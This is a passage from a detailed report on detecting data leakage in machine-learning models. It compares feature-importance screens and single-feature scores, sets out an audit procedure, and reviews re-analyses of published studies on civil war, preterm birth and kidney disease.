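| Ordinary MDI | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Impurity decrease on out-of-bag cases | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Nembrini and colleagues' correction | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Zhou and Hooker's correction | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
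| MDI-oob | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

With deep trees, ordinary MDI scored 0.12 in the simulation, far worse than a random ranking, because it consistently ranked features with many values first. Larger leaves alone raised the score to 0.63, so much of the improvement required no correction. Zhou and Hooker's correction and MDI-oob performed about equally well.

### MDI+ and other recent work

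Agarwal and colleagues also changed the model used to calculate importance. Their result about R² shows that a decision tree is equivalent to a linear regression in which each split is an input. Their measure, MDI+, replaces this regression with one that penalises large coefficients, and it adds the original feature to the inputs because a tree approximates a smooth trend poorly. To score a feature, MDI+ predicts each case from a regression fitted without that case, using only the inputs derived from that feature, and measures how good the predictions are. In simulations based on four real data sets, MDI+ was better at ranking relevant features above irrelevant ones than MDI, MDI-oob and two other popular measures, often by more than 10%.

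A screen also needs to be stable, since a list of suspects that changes with every run is of little use. Agarwal and colleagues ranked 5,000 genes by how well they predicted the response of 472 cancer cell lines to each of 24 drugs, and repeated the ranking on 32 random train/test splits. For 22 of the drugs, MDI+ had the fewest different genes in its top ten across the splits. MDI-oob was significantly less stable than ordinary MDI, probably because it calculates each tree's importances from only a third of the cases. Using left-out cases reduces the bias but can make the ranking noisier, especially in small data sets.

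In *Just add noise*, Li and Melikechi (2026) propose a much simpler remedy for tables that mix categorical and continuous features. They add a small amount of random noise to each categorical feature before training the forest. A yes/no flag coded as 0 or 1 might then have values such as 0.02 and 0.97, which gives it as many possible cut-offs as a continuous feature while keeping the two groups separate. They report that this is very effective at removing the bias. Useless features would still have importances above zero, because the calculation still uses the training cases, but importances should be more comparable across feature types.

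Other recent work deals with correlated features. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting (2025)* weights the samples in each node differently when choosing a split, to reduce the correlation between features. This can't separate exact copies of a leak, because no set of weights makes a column independent of its own duplicate. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests (2026)* instead removes all features correlated with a given feature before measuring that feature's importance by shuffling. That seems better suited to finding leaks, since each copy would be judged without the others to replace it.

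The reported gains from MDI-oob, MDI+ and the mixed impurity formula call for caution, because the people who proposed these measures also ran the tests in which they did best. Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026), in *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, examined 28 studies of filter methods, which score features without training the final model. On average, the new methods beat all their competitors on 78% of the data sets in the papers that introduced them. The figure tended to be lower in studies with more data sets and more competitors. Ebiele and colleagues didn't test MDI, which comes from a trained model, and the pattern could partly reflect older methods becoming harder to beat as the field matures.

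Results for MDI corrections vary with the test. With deep trees, the correction by Nembrini and colleagues scored 0.56 in the simulation by Li and colleagues, compared with 0.72 for Zhou and Hooker's measure. In Zhou and Hooker's own simulation, the two performed similarly, placing the one informative feature at average ranks of 1.9 and 1.7 out of 10.

These tests also used weak signals, such as a difference between 45% and 55%, rather than leaks. A flag that separates patients with a 64% risk from patients with a 2% risk should rank near the top under any of the measures, unless the leaves are tiny or the table contains dozens of copies of the flag. The choice of measure matters more for a faint leak in a yes/no column, because ordinary MDI may rank it last, where nobody would look.

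## Other screens, and what no screen can decide

Impurity-based importance works only for tree-based models, and it can rank a weak leak in a yes/no column below pure noise. Other screens score each feature separately, measure how a trained model uses its features, or examine the program instead of the data. They fail in different situations, so one may catch a leak that another misses.

### Single-feature scores

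The simplest screens test how well each feature predicts the label on its own. *Data leakage and shift detection in Driverless AI*, the documentation of a commercial machine-learning product, describes a two-stage version. The program first trains a model on all the features. It then builds a small model on each important feature alone and reports the feature as a potential leak if that model has a high AUROC.

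Chakravorty and Elsayed (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection*, use a score that needs no trained model. (Cryptojacking is the use of other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency without permission.) For each value v of a feature f, they find the most common label among the cases with that value and predict it for all of them. The share of correct predictions is

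L(f) = Σ (n_v / N) × max p(label | v)

where n_v is the number of cases with value v and N is the number of all cases. If one label is very common, every feature has a high L. They therefore rescale it using p_maj, the share of the most common label:

L*(f) = (L(f) − p_maj) / (1 − p_maj)

L* is 0 for a feature that predicts the label no better than always guessing the most common one, and 1 for a feature that determines the label.

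In the example of 1,000 patients, p_maj is 0.9. The lookup predicts disease for the 125 patients with the drug flag and is right for 80 of them. It predicts no disease for the other 875 and is right for 855. L is 0.935, so L* is 0.035/0.1, or 0.35. Most patients are healthy whether or not they are obese, so the obesity flag never changes the prediction and its L* is 0. The table compares L* with the score in *bioLeak*, which is twice the distance of the AUROC from 0.5.

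| Feature | L | L* | 2 × \|AUROC − 0.5\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug flag | 0.935 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Obesity flag | 0.900 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Code found in five cases and nobody else | 0.905 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Random, unique patient number | 1.000 | 1 | typically about 0.05 |

The patient number has a perfect L* because each value occurs only once, so the most common label for that value is always correct. Developers can avoid this false alarm by building the lookup on training cases and scoring it on test cases, whose patient numbers won't be in the lookup.

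An L* of 0.35 is low for such a strong leak. For a yes/no flag that appears mostly on cases, L* is the number of flagged cases minus the number of flagged healthy patients, divided by the total number of cases, here (80 − 45)/100. The same flag rate among healthy patients therefore lowers L* more when the disease is rare. With 9,900 healthy patients instead of 900, the same 5% rate would put the drug flag on 495 of them, outnumbering the 80 flagged cases. The lookup would then predict that everyone is healthy, and L* would be 0, although the AUROC would still be 0.875.

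Chakravorty and Elsayed applied L* to a dataset of 357,952 records of traffic between internet-connected devices, of which 97.2% were normal and the rest were attacks. Of the 12 features, only the time stamp exceeded their threshold of 0.95, with an L* of 0.998. They explain that the attacks had been recorded in blocks of time, so a record's time nearly determines its label. The high L* is weak evidence by itself, because any column of nearly unique values would have one. Retraining without the time stamp gave better evidence, as the F1 for attacks on the test data fell from 0.999 to 0.90. The time stamp is a shortcut feature rather than leakage, since a detector in use would know the time, but future attacks won't fall into the same blocks.

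They removed one feature because of its L* score. They removed six more by judgement, because identifiers and raw addresses are specific to one dataset and may not carry over to another. Two of the six had an L* of only 0.025 and 0.015. They also removed one kind of address with an L* of 0.335 but kept another with 0.333. With the remaining five features, F1 was 0.59.

Single-feature scores also miss leaks that are noisy or spread over several columns. A threshold of 0.95 caught only one of the 31 leaky columns in Bondora's loan records, and in the ovarian cancer data the noisy copy of the outcome scored 0.540, below the threshold of 0.9. *bioLeak* therefore adds a joint test, which condenses the features into a few weighted combinations and checks whether these predict the label better than chance. In simulations where the features had no genuine predictive value, the joint test flagged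 74% of the datasets with a planted leak and 6% of the clean ones. When the features did have genuine value, it flagged the clean datasets too, so on most real data a positive result is little evidence of leakage.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much a trained model relies on a feature. As scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* explains, developers record the model's score s, shuffle the values of feature j among the cases, and score the model again. They repeat the shuffle K times and calculate

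importance(j) = s − (1/K) × Σ s(j, k)

where s(j, k) is the score after the k-th shuffle. The method works with any kind of model. On held-out data it avoids the main false alarm of impurity-based importance, since a column of random numbers scores close to zero, while a leaky feature keeps its importance. If a model uses only the drug flag, shuffling the flag lowers the AUROC from 0.875 to 0.5, which gives the flag an importance of 0.375.

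Duplicate columns nearly erase this signal. Suppose the pharmacy's records contain an exact copy of the drug flag. Half the trees in a forest use the original, and the other half use the copy. If developers shuffle one column, the trees that use the other are unaffected, so the AUROC falls only to about 0.83 and each column has an importance of about 0.04. With three equally used copies, each has an importance of zero on average, because the two intact copies outweigh the shuffled one. Shuffling can then only randomly reorder patients whom the intact copies rank as equal.

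scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features* shows the same effect in real data. A random forest classifies breast tumours with 97% accuracy, but shuffling any single feature lowers its accuracy on the training data by at most 0.012. On the test data, the changes look like chance. The suggested remedy is to group features that are strongly correlated, keep one from each group and retrain. The new forest is also 97% accurate, and no feature has a near-duplicate to replace it. Shuffling all the columns of a group together, in the same order, would work too, and in the example it would restore the drug's importance of 0.375.

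The choice of score also matters, especially when one label is rare. Suppose again that there are 9,900 healthy patients, so that patients with the drug flag have a 14% risk of disease. A model that predicts disease only when the risk is above 50% would predict it for nobody. Its accuracy would be 99% with or without shuffling the flag, so the flag's importance measured by accuracy would be zero.

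### SHAP values and a test with planted leaks

SHAP values divide a single prediction among the features. The calculation starts from the model's average prediction and adds the features one at a time. A feature's SHAP value is the change it causes, averaged over all possible orders. In a model that uses only the drug flag, the flag raises the predicted risk from 0.10 to 0.64 for a patient who has it, so its SHAP value is +0.54. If the model relies equally on two identical copies of the flag, each has a value of +0.27. SHAP therefore splits a duplicated leak's importance between the copies, much as impurity-based importance does, but doesn't reduce it to almost nothing.

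If the model uses only one of the copies, the result depends on how the calculation fills in the features it hasn't added yet. If it fills them in at random, the unused copy has a SHAP value of zero. If it chooses values that fit the features already added, the unused copy reveals the drug flag and receives half the credit. Upendra, Dorais and colleagues (2026) name this dependence as a limitation of SHAP, along with the amount of computing it needs, in *Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning*.

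SHAP values have two advantages for finding leaks. They have a sign, so they could have shown whether the code for a corneal injury raised or lowered the predicted risk of death in hospital, which the importance ranking left open. They are also calculated for each patient. A code in only five records may have a small average value but very large values for those five patients, so it is worth sorting features by their largest values as well as their averages. However, the calculation doesn't use the labels, so a feature that the model has overfitted to can have large SHAP values even on test data.

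Upendra and colleagues tested a related method, integrated gradients, on leaks they had planted. The method changes a model's inputs gradually from zero to their actual values and adds up each input's effect on the prediction along the way. Their model makes predictions from several linked tables after receiving labelled examples. The researchers added columns derived from the labels to the examples but not to the cases the model had to predict, so relying on the leaks would lower its score. The table shows results for three leaks planted in the main table of each database.

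| Database | Chance that a planted column ranks above an ordinary one | Share of planted columns flagged | Share of flagged columns that were planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| rel-event | 0.99 | 100% | 16% |
| rel-trial | 0.99 | 67% | 100% |
| rel-avito | 0.91 | 0% | none flagged |

The rankings were good, but no single threshold reliably determined which columns to delete. In rel-event, deleting all the flagged columns raised F1 (averaged over the classes) from 0.500 to 0.589, still below the 0.674 the model reached without any leaks. When the leaks were one table away from the main table, they did no harm, and F1 was 0.688. Deleting the flagged columns in that case lowered F1 to 0.561, because about 85% of them were legitimate. Letting a screen delete features automatically can therefore produce a worse model than doing nothing.

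### Removing features and retraining

Another approach is to remove a feature, retrain the model and compare the two scores. This shows how well a model can do without the feature, whereas shuffling shows how much an existing model relies on it. If the feature is a leak, the difference between the scores is how much it inflated the original one.

Testing features one by one is slow, since 300 features and five folds require 1,500 extra training runs. It also misses duplicates, because if the table contains two copies of the drug flag, removing either one changes nothing. Removing groups of related features together, such as all prescriptions, solves both problems, but someone who knows what the columns mean has to form the groups.

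It is best to define the feature groups before training, as Bin Tareaf and colleagues did in the heart survey, so that the results can't influence the grouping. They also tuned their models on validation data and used the test data only once for each combination of model, feature group and random split. Even then, retraining measures only how much a feature contributes, and people still have to decide whether that contribution is legitimate.

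### An ovarian cancer protocol

The difficulty is clear in Lakshmi Kumari and Maragathavalli (2026), *A leakage-aware entropy screening protocol for structured biomarker panel evaluation*. They used 1,101 samples from the Prostate, Lung, Colorectal and Ovarian Cancer Screening Trial. Four of their five models had an AUROC of at least 0.9999 with all the numeric features, a result they considered implausible for ovarian cancer.

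They removed variables that recorded death or the end of follow-up, eligibility or enrolment, case-control status, or anything determined after the outcome. To find them, they searched column names for keywords, read the descriptions, and looked at correlations with the label and at feature importances in a preliminary model. The "entropy" in the title measures how the features in a group vary together. It doesn't use the label, and it wasn't part of this screening. After the removals, a model with all 36 blood markers had an AUROC of 0.707, and a panel of seven markers did just as well.

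Lakshmi Kumari and Maragathavalli present the fall in AUROC from nearly 1.0 to about 0.70 as evidence of leakage, but the two models differ in more than the removed variables. The lower-scoring model used only blood markers, whereas the full set of features also included clinical and lifestyle variables. A model given only the clinical and lifestyle variables still had an AUROC of 0.973 after the audit. A model with every permitted feature would probably have scored at least that much, so removing the suspected leaks would account for about 0.03 of the 0.30 drop, and leaving out the clinical and lifestyle variables would account for most of it.

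They attribute the score of 0.973 to well-established risk factors, though they advise caution and testing on outside data. The known risk factors for ovarian cancer are far too weak to explain it. The clinical and lifestyle features probably still contain a leak, or the cases and controls entered the dataset in different ways.

Some of the removed variables may also have been legitimate. Exit status and age at exit are clear leaks if a woman's follow-up ended with her diagnosis. But judging by their names, the removed variables also include the number of days until a participant completed a questionnaire and until staff drew her blood. A doctor looking at the blood results would know both. They could still be shortcut features if the trial took blood from cases and controls at different times, in which case it would be sensible to remove them. Retraining without each kind of variable in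 turn would show how much each contributed, but identifying the leaks requires knowing the trial's procedures.

### Analysing the code

Some tools look for leakage in the program instead of the data. In *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022) describe a tool that follows each dataset through a program, from loading to training and testing. They classified common library functions by whether they process each row separately, combine information from several rows, or duplicate rows. Replacing a missing value with a fixed number is harmless, for example, but calculating a column's average combines rows. If a program combines rows from the training and test sets and then trains on the result, the tool reports a leak. It also reports training on test rows and repeated use of the same test set.

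In one of their examples, a program selects features from purely random data before splitting it, and reports an accuracy of 0.76 instead of about 0.5. The tool finds this error without running the program. It was right 92.9% of the time in their evaluation. They also used it for the large scan of public programs that Apicella and colleagues criticised.

*LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) built the analysis into a widely used code editor and added automatic corrections. If a program processes the data before splitting it, the tool moves the split to an earlier line. If a program reuses a test set, the tool inserts a placeholder for loading new test data, which the developer must still obtain. The evidence for these corrections is thin, since the evaluation used 31 files and three student volunteers.

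Neither tool checks for leaky features. Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues leave them out because finding them requires "a deep understanding of the semantics of the data". The code that loads the 1,000 patients, splits them correctly and trains a model on the drug flag is the same whether doctors prescribed the drug before or after the diagnosis.

### Why the data alone cannot settle the question

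In their letter about the hypertension model, Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues wrote that no statistical method can identify leakage. The drug flag example can support this claim. Suppose doctors at one hospital prescribed the drug years before diagnosis, for a complaint that also raises the risk of the disease, while doctors at another prescribed it after diagnosing the disease. Both hospitals have the same counts as in the example, yet the flag is a legitimate feature for early detection at the first and a leak at the second.

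A screen that uses only the features and labels receives the same table from both hospitals, so if it flags the leak with 90% probability, it also flags the legitimate feature with 90% probability. A better algorithm or more patients wouldn't help, because the two tables would still have the same proportions.

The argument doesn't apply to screens that use other information. The ovarian cancer protocol used column names, and a name such as "exit status" reveals something that the values don't. Developers can also compare the same kind of record at different times. Driverless AI's distribution-shift detection trains a model to predict which of two datasets a row came from. If one dataset contains finished records and the other records as they stand at prediction time, a leaky feature should help the model tell them apart, and the test needs no labels. At the hospital that prescribed the drug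 after diagnosis, the flag would appear on 12.5% of finished records but about 4.5% of those at prediction time. At the other hospital, it would appear on about 12.5% of both. A recent change in prescribing could also cause a difference, so this test isn't conclusive either.

Real tables will rarely match as exactly as the two in the example. If doctors prescribed the drug for an earlier complaint, other columns may record that complaint. Someone who knows what the drug treats can look for it, but that knowledge comes from medicine, not from the table.

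The strength of a feature is evidence too. By Bayes' rule,

odds of a leak after seeing the data = odds before × P(data | leak) / P(data | legitimate feature)

For the two hospitals, the ratio on the right is 1, so the data leave the odds unchanged. The ratio is large for a feature that predicts student dropout perfectly, because legitimate features hardly ever do that, so Paz was right to investigate a perfect score. But the ratio has to come from experience with other data, and some legitimate features do predict perfectly, such as an HbA1c result that is available at prediction time and determines a diagnosis of diabetes.

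Whether a feature is legitimate depends on the task as well as on the feature's history. If the two hospitals only want to count last year's cases, the drug flag is legitimate at both.

### What time stamps add

Time stamps supply part of the missing history. *Controlling leaks*, an article on statistics.com, describes a simple rule that excludes any entry made after prediction time. With accurate time stamps, this rule would keep the drug flag at one hospital and remove it at the other.

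The rule can fail when an event and its entry in the database happen at different times. Suppose a nurse gives a patient a drug at 11:00 but doesn't record it until 15:00, and the model runs at noon. If the database stores only the time of the event, the rule keeps an entry that didn't exist when the model ran. A few such errors can preserve much of a leak. If doctors prescribed the drug after the diagnosis in all 80 cases, but 20 of the prescriptions have a time stamp that is too early, the filtered data will contain 65 patients with the flag, 20 of them cases. Their risk will appear to be 31%, three times the average.

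Filtering by the time of entry is safer but can remove too much. When a hospital changes its software, every old record may receive the date of the transfer, and the filter would then discard diagnoses that doctors had known about for years.

Neither kind of time stamp helps if someone has overwritten the original value. Upendra and colleagues recount an example from *Leakage in data mining*, in which a company used archived copies of other companies' websites to predict which of them would become customers. Some of the websites mentioned products the companies had bought only after the prediction date. The modellers couldn't filter out these mentions by date if no earlier version of the website was available.

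### Using a screen to direct attention

One reply to the argument is that a screen only has to show people where to look, not identify leaks. DataRobot sells tools for detecting leakage, but its *Target Leakage* accepts that no method identifies leakage with complete accuracy and that users need to know their subject. *Controlling leaks* recommends flagging features for review if they are highly correlated with the label. If it takes ten minutes to find out where a column comes from, checking 300 columns takes 50 hours, while checking the 20 that the screen ranks highest takes just over three.

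This is a good defence of screens, and Upendra and colleagues' results support it for leaks in the main table, which ranked high in all three databases. But it doesn't justify treating unflagged features as safe. When the planted leaks were two tables away, a planted column had only a 43% chance of ranking above an ordinary one in rel-trial and a 41% chance in rel-avito, which is worse than a random ranking. Those leaks had little effect on the predictions, so missing them did little harm to that model, but another model trained on the same data might have used them. A screen that flags nothing is therefore weak evidence that a dataset has no leaks.

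### An audit in order

The order of the checks matters because people who have seen the scores may be reluctant to give up a feature that raises them.

1. **Fix the prediction time.** Developers should write down when the model will run, on which patients, and what decision it will inform. "At triage, for patients without a diagnosis" is specific enough to rule features in or out, and "early detection" isn't.

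2. **Trace when each variable is stored.** For every column, developers should find out who enters the value, when the system stores it and whether anyone can change it later. The people who enter the data often know this better than the documentation does. If nobody can say when a value became available, the main analysis should leave it out.

3. **Screen the remaining features.** It helps to combine screens with different weaknesses, such as impurity-based importance, single-feature AUROC and the shuffling of related columns as a group, and to add a column of random numbers for comparison.

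4. **Question the top features.** For each one, someone who knows the records should ask whether the value would look the same for a patient whose outcome nobody knows yet. They should also ask whether it reflects a decision that staff took because they already suspected the outcome.

5. **Remove and retrain.** Developers should remove suspected leaks in groups and compare the scores on the same split. They should then repeat the screen to find any masked copies. If they can't establish whether a feature is legitimate, they should report the score both with and without it.

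6. **Test on later data.** Finished records from a later year can contain the same leak, so developers should save each new patient's record at prediction time, run the unchanged model on it, and add the label once the outcome is known. Researchers who have only an old archive have to rely on the second step instead.

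## How often leakage changes published results

People who review a whole field can rarely audit each paper thoroughly, because they often have only the text. The 294 flawed papers in Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 article come from 22 such reviews across 17 fields. As of its May 2024 update, the Princeton University list had 648 papers from 41 reviews across 30 fields. Leakage was among the errors in every review.

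### What the list of 648 papers can show

Kapoor and Narayanan looked for papers by researchers who had documented errors in their own fields. They couldn't search systematically because each field has its own names for the same mistakes, so they call their total a lower bound. Most of these researchers also read only the papers they reviewed, not the code, which can contain errors that the text doesn't reveal.

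The total more than doubled in nine months. The additions include reviews from 2001 and 2012, and a single review of legal research accounts for 156 of the 354 new papers, so the increase doesn't mean that leakage was spreading.

The list also does not give an overall error rate. Only 20 of the 41 entries include the number of papers the reviewers examined, and seven entries concern a single flawed paper. Among entries with both the number examined and the number flawed, the share of flawed papers ranges from 15% to 100%. The table shows nine of the 20 entries.

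| Field and year of review | Papers examined | Papers with errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite imaging, 2019 | 17 | 17 | 100% |
| Law, 2023 | 171 | 156 | 91% |
| Medicine (preterm birth), 2021 | 24 | 21 | 88% |
| Radiology, 2022 | 50 | 39 | 78% |
| Computer security, 2022 | 30 | 22 | 73% |
| Neuropsychiatry, 2020 | 100 | 53 | 53% |
| Medicine, 2012 | 71 | 27 | 38% |
| Radiology (covid-19), 2021 | 62 | 16 | 26% |
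| Neuroimaging, 2021 | 122 | 18 | 15% |

Together, the 20 entries list 560 flawed papers out of 1,014, or 55%. That is a poor estimate for machine-learning research in general, because people are more likely to review a field when they already suspect something is wrong. The review of law papers alone accounts for more than a quarter of the 560, and without it the share is 48%. The reviewers also looked for different things. The two radiology reviews, published a year apart, found errors in 26% and 78% of papers, but the second reported five kinds of error and the first only three.

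The total also depends on a broad definition of leakage. Fourteen of the 41 entries include papers with no separate test set, a problem many people would call overfitting rather than leakage.

*Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of security research that uses large language models, also found leakage in 57% of the papers it considered. The concern is that a model may have seen the test examples during training. In an experiment on finding software flaws, adding a fifth of the test set to the training data raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11. This shows that such a leak can raise scores, but not how much the published scores would fall without leakage.

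Leaky features are a small part of this evidence. Only seven of the 41 entries on the Princeton University list include illegitimate features. Those seven entries cover 228 papers, but most of the seven also include other faults, and the list doesn't show how many papers had each fault. One of the seven is for the hypertension model from Maine.

Leaky features may be rarer than other faults, or just harder to find. A reviewer can often tell from a methods section that researchers selected features before splitting the data, but recognising a leaky feature takes knowledge of the subject. Ramadan and colleagues looked for billing codes, one kind of leaky feature, and found them among the features of 37 of 92 hospital studies. This suggests that reviewers miss many leaky features.

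### From a flaw to a failed conclusion

A flawed paper can still reach a correct conclusion, but people often cite counts of flawed papers as if they were counts of false results. Some flaws, such as scaling features before the split, can leave a paper's score almost unchanged. Even when correcting a flaw lowers the score, the conclusion may still hold. In the US heart survey, removing two leaky features lowered AUROC from 0.89 to 0.84. This would refute a claim to beat an older model with an AUROC of 0.86, but not a claim to do better than chance. According to the Princeton University page, a reproducibility failure doesn't make a claim wrong. The evidence may fall short of the accepted standard, or the claim may hold only in narrower circumstances.

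Sometimes it isn't possible to establish that a paper has the flaw. In *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, Roy (2026) examined a public dataset of 7,043 telephone customers that researchers use to predict who will cancel. The most cited study reports an accuracy of 99.01%. It balanced the data with artificial cases, but papers on this dataset rarely make clear whether balancing came before or after splitting. Roy showed that balancing first raises F1 by an average of 13.1 points across ten types of model. Roy didn't rebuild the 99% study and rightly doesn't attribute its score to leakage, because showing that the mistake can raise scores doesn't show that this study made it.

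To find out whether a conclusion fails, someone has to correct the analysis and rerun it. Two projects have done this, one for a group of papers on civil war and the other for a group on preterm birth.

### Civil war prediction

Political scientists use features such as national income, poverty and whether a country is a democracy to predict where civil wars will break out. Several papers had reported that complex models, such as random forests, did this far better than logistic regression, a much older method. Kapoor and Narayanan searched for such research and found 124 papers. They kept the 12 that focused on predicting civil war, used separate training and test data, and shared their complete code and data. They read the code as well as the text, and re-ran the analysis wherever they found an error.

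Four of the 12 papers had errors, and they were exactly the four that claimed complex models were better:

- Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) filled in missing values in the training and test data together.
- Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) incorrectly reused a dataset whose missing values had already been filled in.
- Wang (2019) made the same mistake.
- Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019) used features that were stand-ins for the outcome. (This is a different Kaufman from the one who co-wrote the 2012 definition of leakage.)

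After correction, the complex models were no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, by Wang, the complex models' advantage in AUROC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. The logistic regressions performed this well even though they were designed to explain past wars rather than predict new ones.

Leakage had raised the scores of both kinds of model, but it helped the complex ones more because they can fit more kinds of false patterns. Leakage can therefore distort comparisons between models even when every model uses the same data. In Sharma's benchmark, too, copying test cases into the training set helped random forests far more than logistic regression.

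The same benchmark found almost no effect from filling in missing values before the split, but its method used no labels. If a program uses the outcome to fill in missing values, those values carry information about the outcome. The effect can then be large, as it was here, when many values are missing.

If the errors had fallen on four of the 12 papers at random, the chance of their falling on exactly those four would have been 1 in 495. Leakage can produce a surprising advantage for complex models, so papers that report such an advantage are more likely to contain leakage. But the four papers aren't fully independent, because Wang's is a published comment on the one by Muchlinski and colleagues, and two of the four contain the same mistake.

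For the same reason, 4 out of 12 is a poor estimate of how common leakage is in the field. The study doesn't cover prediction papers that kept their code or data private. It also doesn't establish how predictable civil wars are, since the failed claim was about which method predicts them better.

A paper's conclusion can be weak even without leakage. Nine of the 12 papers compared models without a significance test or any measure of uncertainty. In one of the papers without leakage, Blair and Sambanis reported an AUROC of 0.85 and claimed that their model outperformed others, but their test data contained only 11 outbreaks of civil war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for that AUROC and found that the model was not significantly better than any of the four they compared it with.

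All four papers with leakage had appeared in leading journals. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a post in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter AI Snake Oil, mentions a cancer study in *Nature* that was cited more than 600 times before anyone discovered leakage in it.

### Preterm birth

In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020) re-implemented 11 studies that predict preterm birth from the electrical activity of the uterus. All 11 used a public database of recordings from 300 pregnancies, 38 of which ended before 37 weeks. Many reported nearly perfect scores, although doctors still find preterm birth hard to predict.

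All 11 had used oversampling, which adds artificial cases to the rarer group. A common method, SMOTE, creates each one by picking a point between a real case and one of its neighbours. Balancing this database takes about 224 artificial preterm cases, which then make up roughly 85% of all preterm cases. If researchers split the data afterwards, most of the preterm cases in the test set are blends of real ones, many of which are in the training set, so a model can recognise them by their closeness to the training cases.

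Vandewiele and colleagues used pure noise to show that oversampling with SMOTE before the train-test split inflates performance. They generated 10,000 cases with five random features and labelled a random tenth of them positive. A model reached an AUROC of 0.95 when they applied SMOTE before the split, 0.48 when they applied it after, and 0.49 without it.

They then ran each of the 11 methods with oversampling before the split, and again with oversampling after it. The table covers the six studies that reported an AUROC for all recordings.

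| Year of study | Reported | Re-implemented, oversampling before the split | Re-implemented, oversampling after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.920 | 0.966 | 0.608 |
| 2015 | 0.986 | 0.961 | 0.574 |
| 2015 | 0.940 | 0.964 | 0.470 |
| 2016 | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.543 |
| 2016 | 0.940 | 0.956 | 0.507 |
| 2018 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.624 |

For six of the 11 methods, the average AUROC fell from a reported 0.96 to 0.55 after correction. The other five had corrected AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.57. None of the 11 exceeded 0.66, even with the best of 19 oversampling methods, carefully tuned. The conclusion that these methods predict preterm birth almost perfectly therefore does not hold, although better features or a larger database might still give useful predictions.

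The evidence that the original teams oversampled before splitting the data is indirect, because Vandewiele and colleagues had to rebuild the methods from the published descriptions. Where details were missing, they chose whatever performed best. Even so, they came close to the reported scores only when they oversampled before the split, and small differences between the rebuilt and original methods are very unlikely to explain a gap of 0.4.

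Some of the evidence behind the preterm birth entry in the list of 648 papers is weaker. The entry counts 21 of 24 studies as flawed, but Vandewiele and colleagues re-ran only 11 of them. Two others had cut recordings into segments, which risks putting parts of one recording on both sides of the split. The remaining eight had tested their models on a selected part of the database. Testing this way makes the scores less certain and avoids the difficulty of finding rare cases, but nobody measured how much it changed the scores. One of the three studies that Vandewiele and colleagues considered sound had also tested on selected parts, but it repeated the selection 100 times and reported an AUROC of only 0.60.

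Re-implementing 11 studies required programming more than 50 features. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) proposes a quicker check that uses only the reported scores. It can expose a flaw but can't supply the corrected score. If a test set contains 38 preterm cases, the true-positive rate can be 36/38 (0.947) or 37/38 (0.974) but not 0.96. A paper that reports 0.96 must have tested on different cases, possibly artificial ones. Averages over several folds allow more values, so a program has to check every possible way of dividing the cases.

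### Two reviews of kidney-disease prediction

Chronic kidney disease is a good test of how reviewers should treat leaky features, because doctors define it partly by laboratory values that models also commonly use as features. Two 2026 reviews reached different kinds of conclusions about it.

The larger one, *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, covers 169 studies published between 2021 and 2026. It counts a study as prediction only if the study has an identifiable starting time, the features were available by then, the outcome came later, and the length of time between the start and the outcome is clear. Only 46 studies (27%) met these conditions. Another 122 (72%) identified disease that was already present, and one was unclear. The 122 included all 70 studies that used public benchmark data. Because 60 of those 70 relied on the same 400 patients, their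 nearly perfect scores are not independent evidence.

Identifying existing disease is a legitimate task, so these 122 studies don't necessarily have leakage. Their mistake is presenting the result as early prediction. The reviewers list four ways leakage could have occurred: features that encode the outcome, information from after the starting time, processing before the data were split, and records from the same patient on both sides of the split. They don't conclude that every study using such procedures had leakage, because many papers describe the procedures too vaguely. They rated the risk of bias from features as "unclear" for 168 of the 169 studies, partly because the papers reported so little about timing.

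Hossain, Kibria and Shahriar (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction*, gave each of 19 studies a leakage score:

L = 2 × DL + PL + 2 × TL

DL is 1 if the features include a value used to diagnose the disease, such as creatinine. PL runs from 0 to 2 and measures how closely other features stand in for those values. TL is 1 if any feature dates from after the outcome. A score of 3 or more counts as high leakage. The 14 studies with high leakage had an average accuracy of 95.5%, compared with 80.2% for the other five. Hossain and colleagues attribute this 15-point difference to leakage.

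That estimate is probably much too high, because the two groups used different data. Eight of the 14 high-leakage studies used the public data on 400 patients, and none of the five studies in the other group did. If those patients are easy to classify, the high-leakage group would have scored better even without leakage.

Hossain and colleagues also ran a fairer test, adding leaky features to four models while keeping the data the same. Accuracy rose by 1.25 to 7.5 points, from 92.5–97.5% to 98.75–100%. All the accuracies are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests a test set of 80 patients. The gains would then mean one to six more patients classified correctly. This test doesn't support an estimate of 15 points, though the effect might be larger on harder data because these models had little room to improve.

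The classification also has problems. One of the five low-leakage studies used a diagnostic value, the ratio of albumin to creatinine in urine, and was classed as low-leakage only because its total score was 2. Hossain and colleagues found no features dating from after the outcome, but they explain that most of the datasets had no clear order of events, which would have made such features hard to detect.

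The two reviews also disagree about what makes a feature illegitimate. Suppose a study uses creatinine levels from 2020 to predict which healthy people will develop kidney disease by 2023. Under the larger review's conditions, this is genuine prediction, but Hossain and colleagues would count it as direct leakage. They gave one study a score of 4 for relying on creatinine, even though they noted that its features came before the outcome. The larger review's approach is better because a doctor would have the creatinine result at prediction time and could properly use it.

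### Analyses by AI agents

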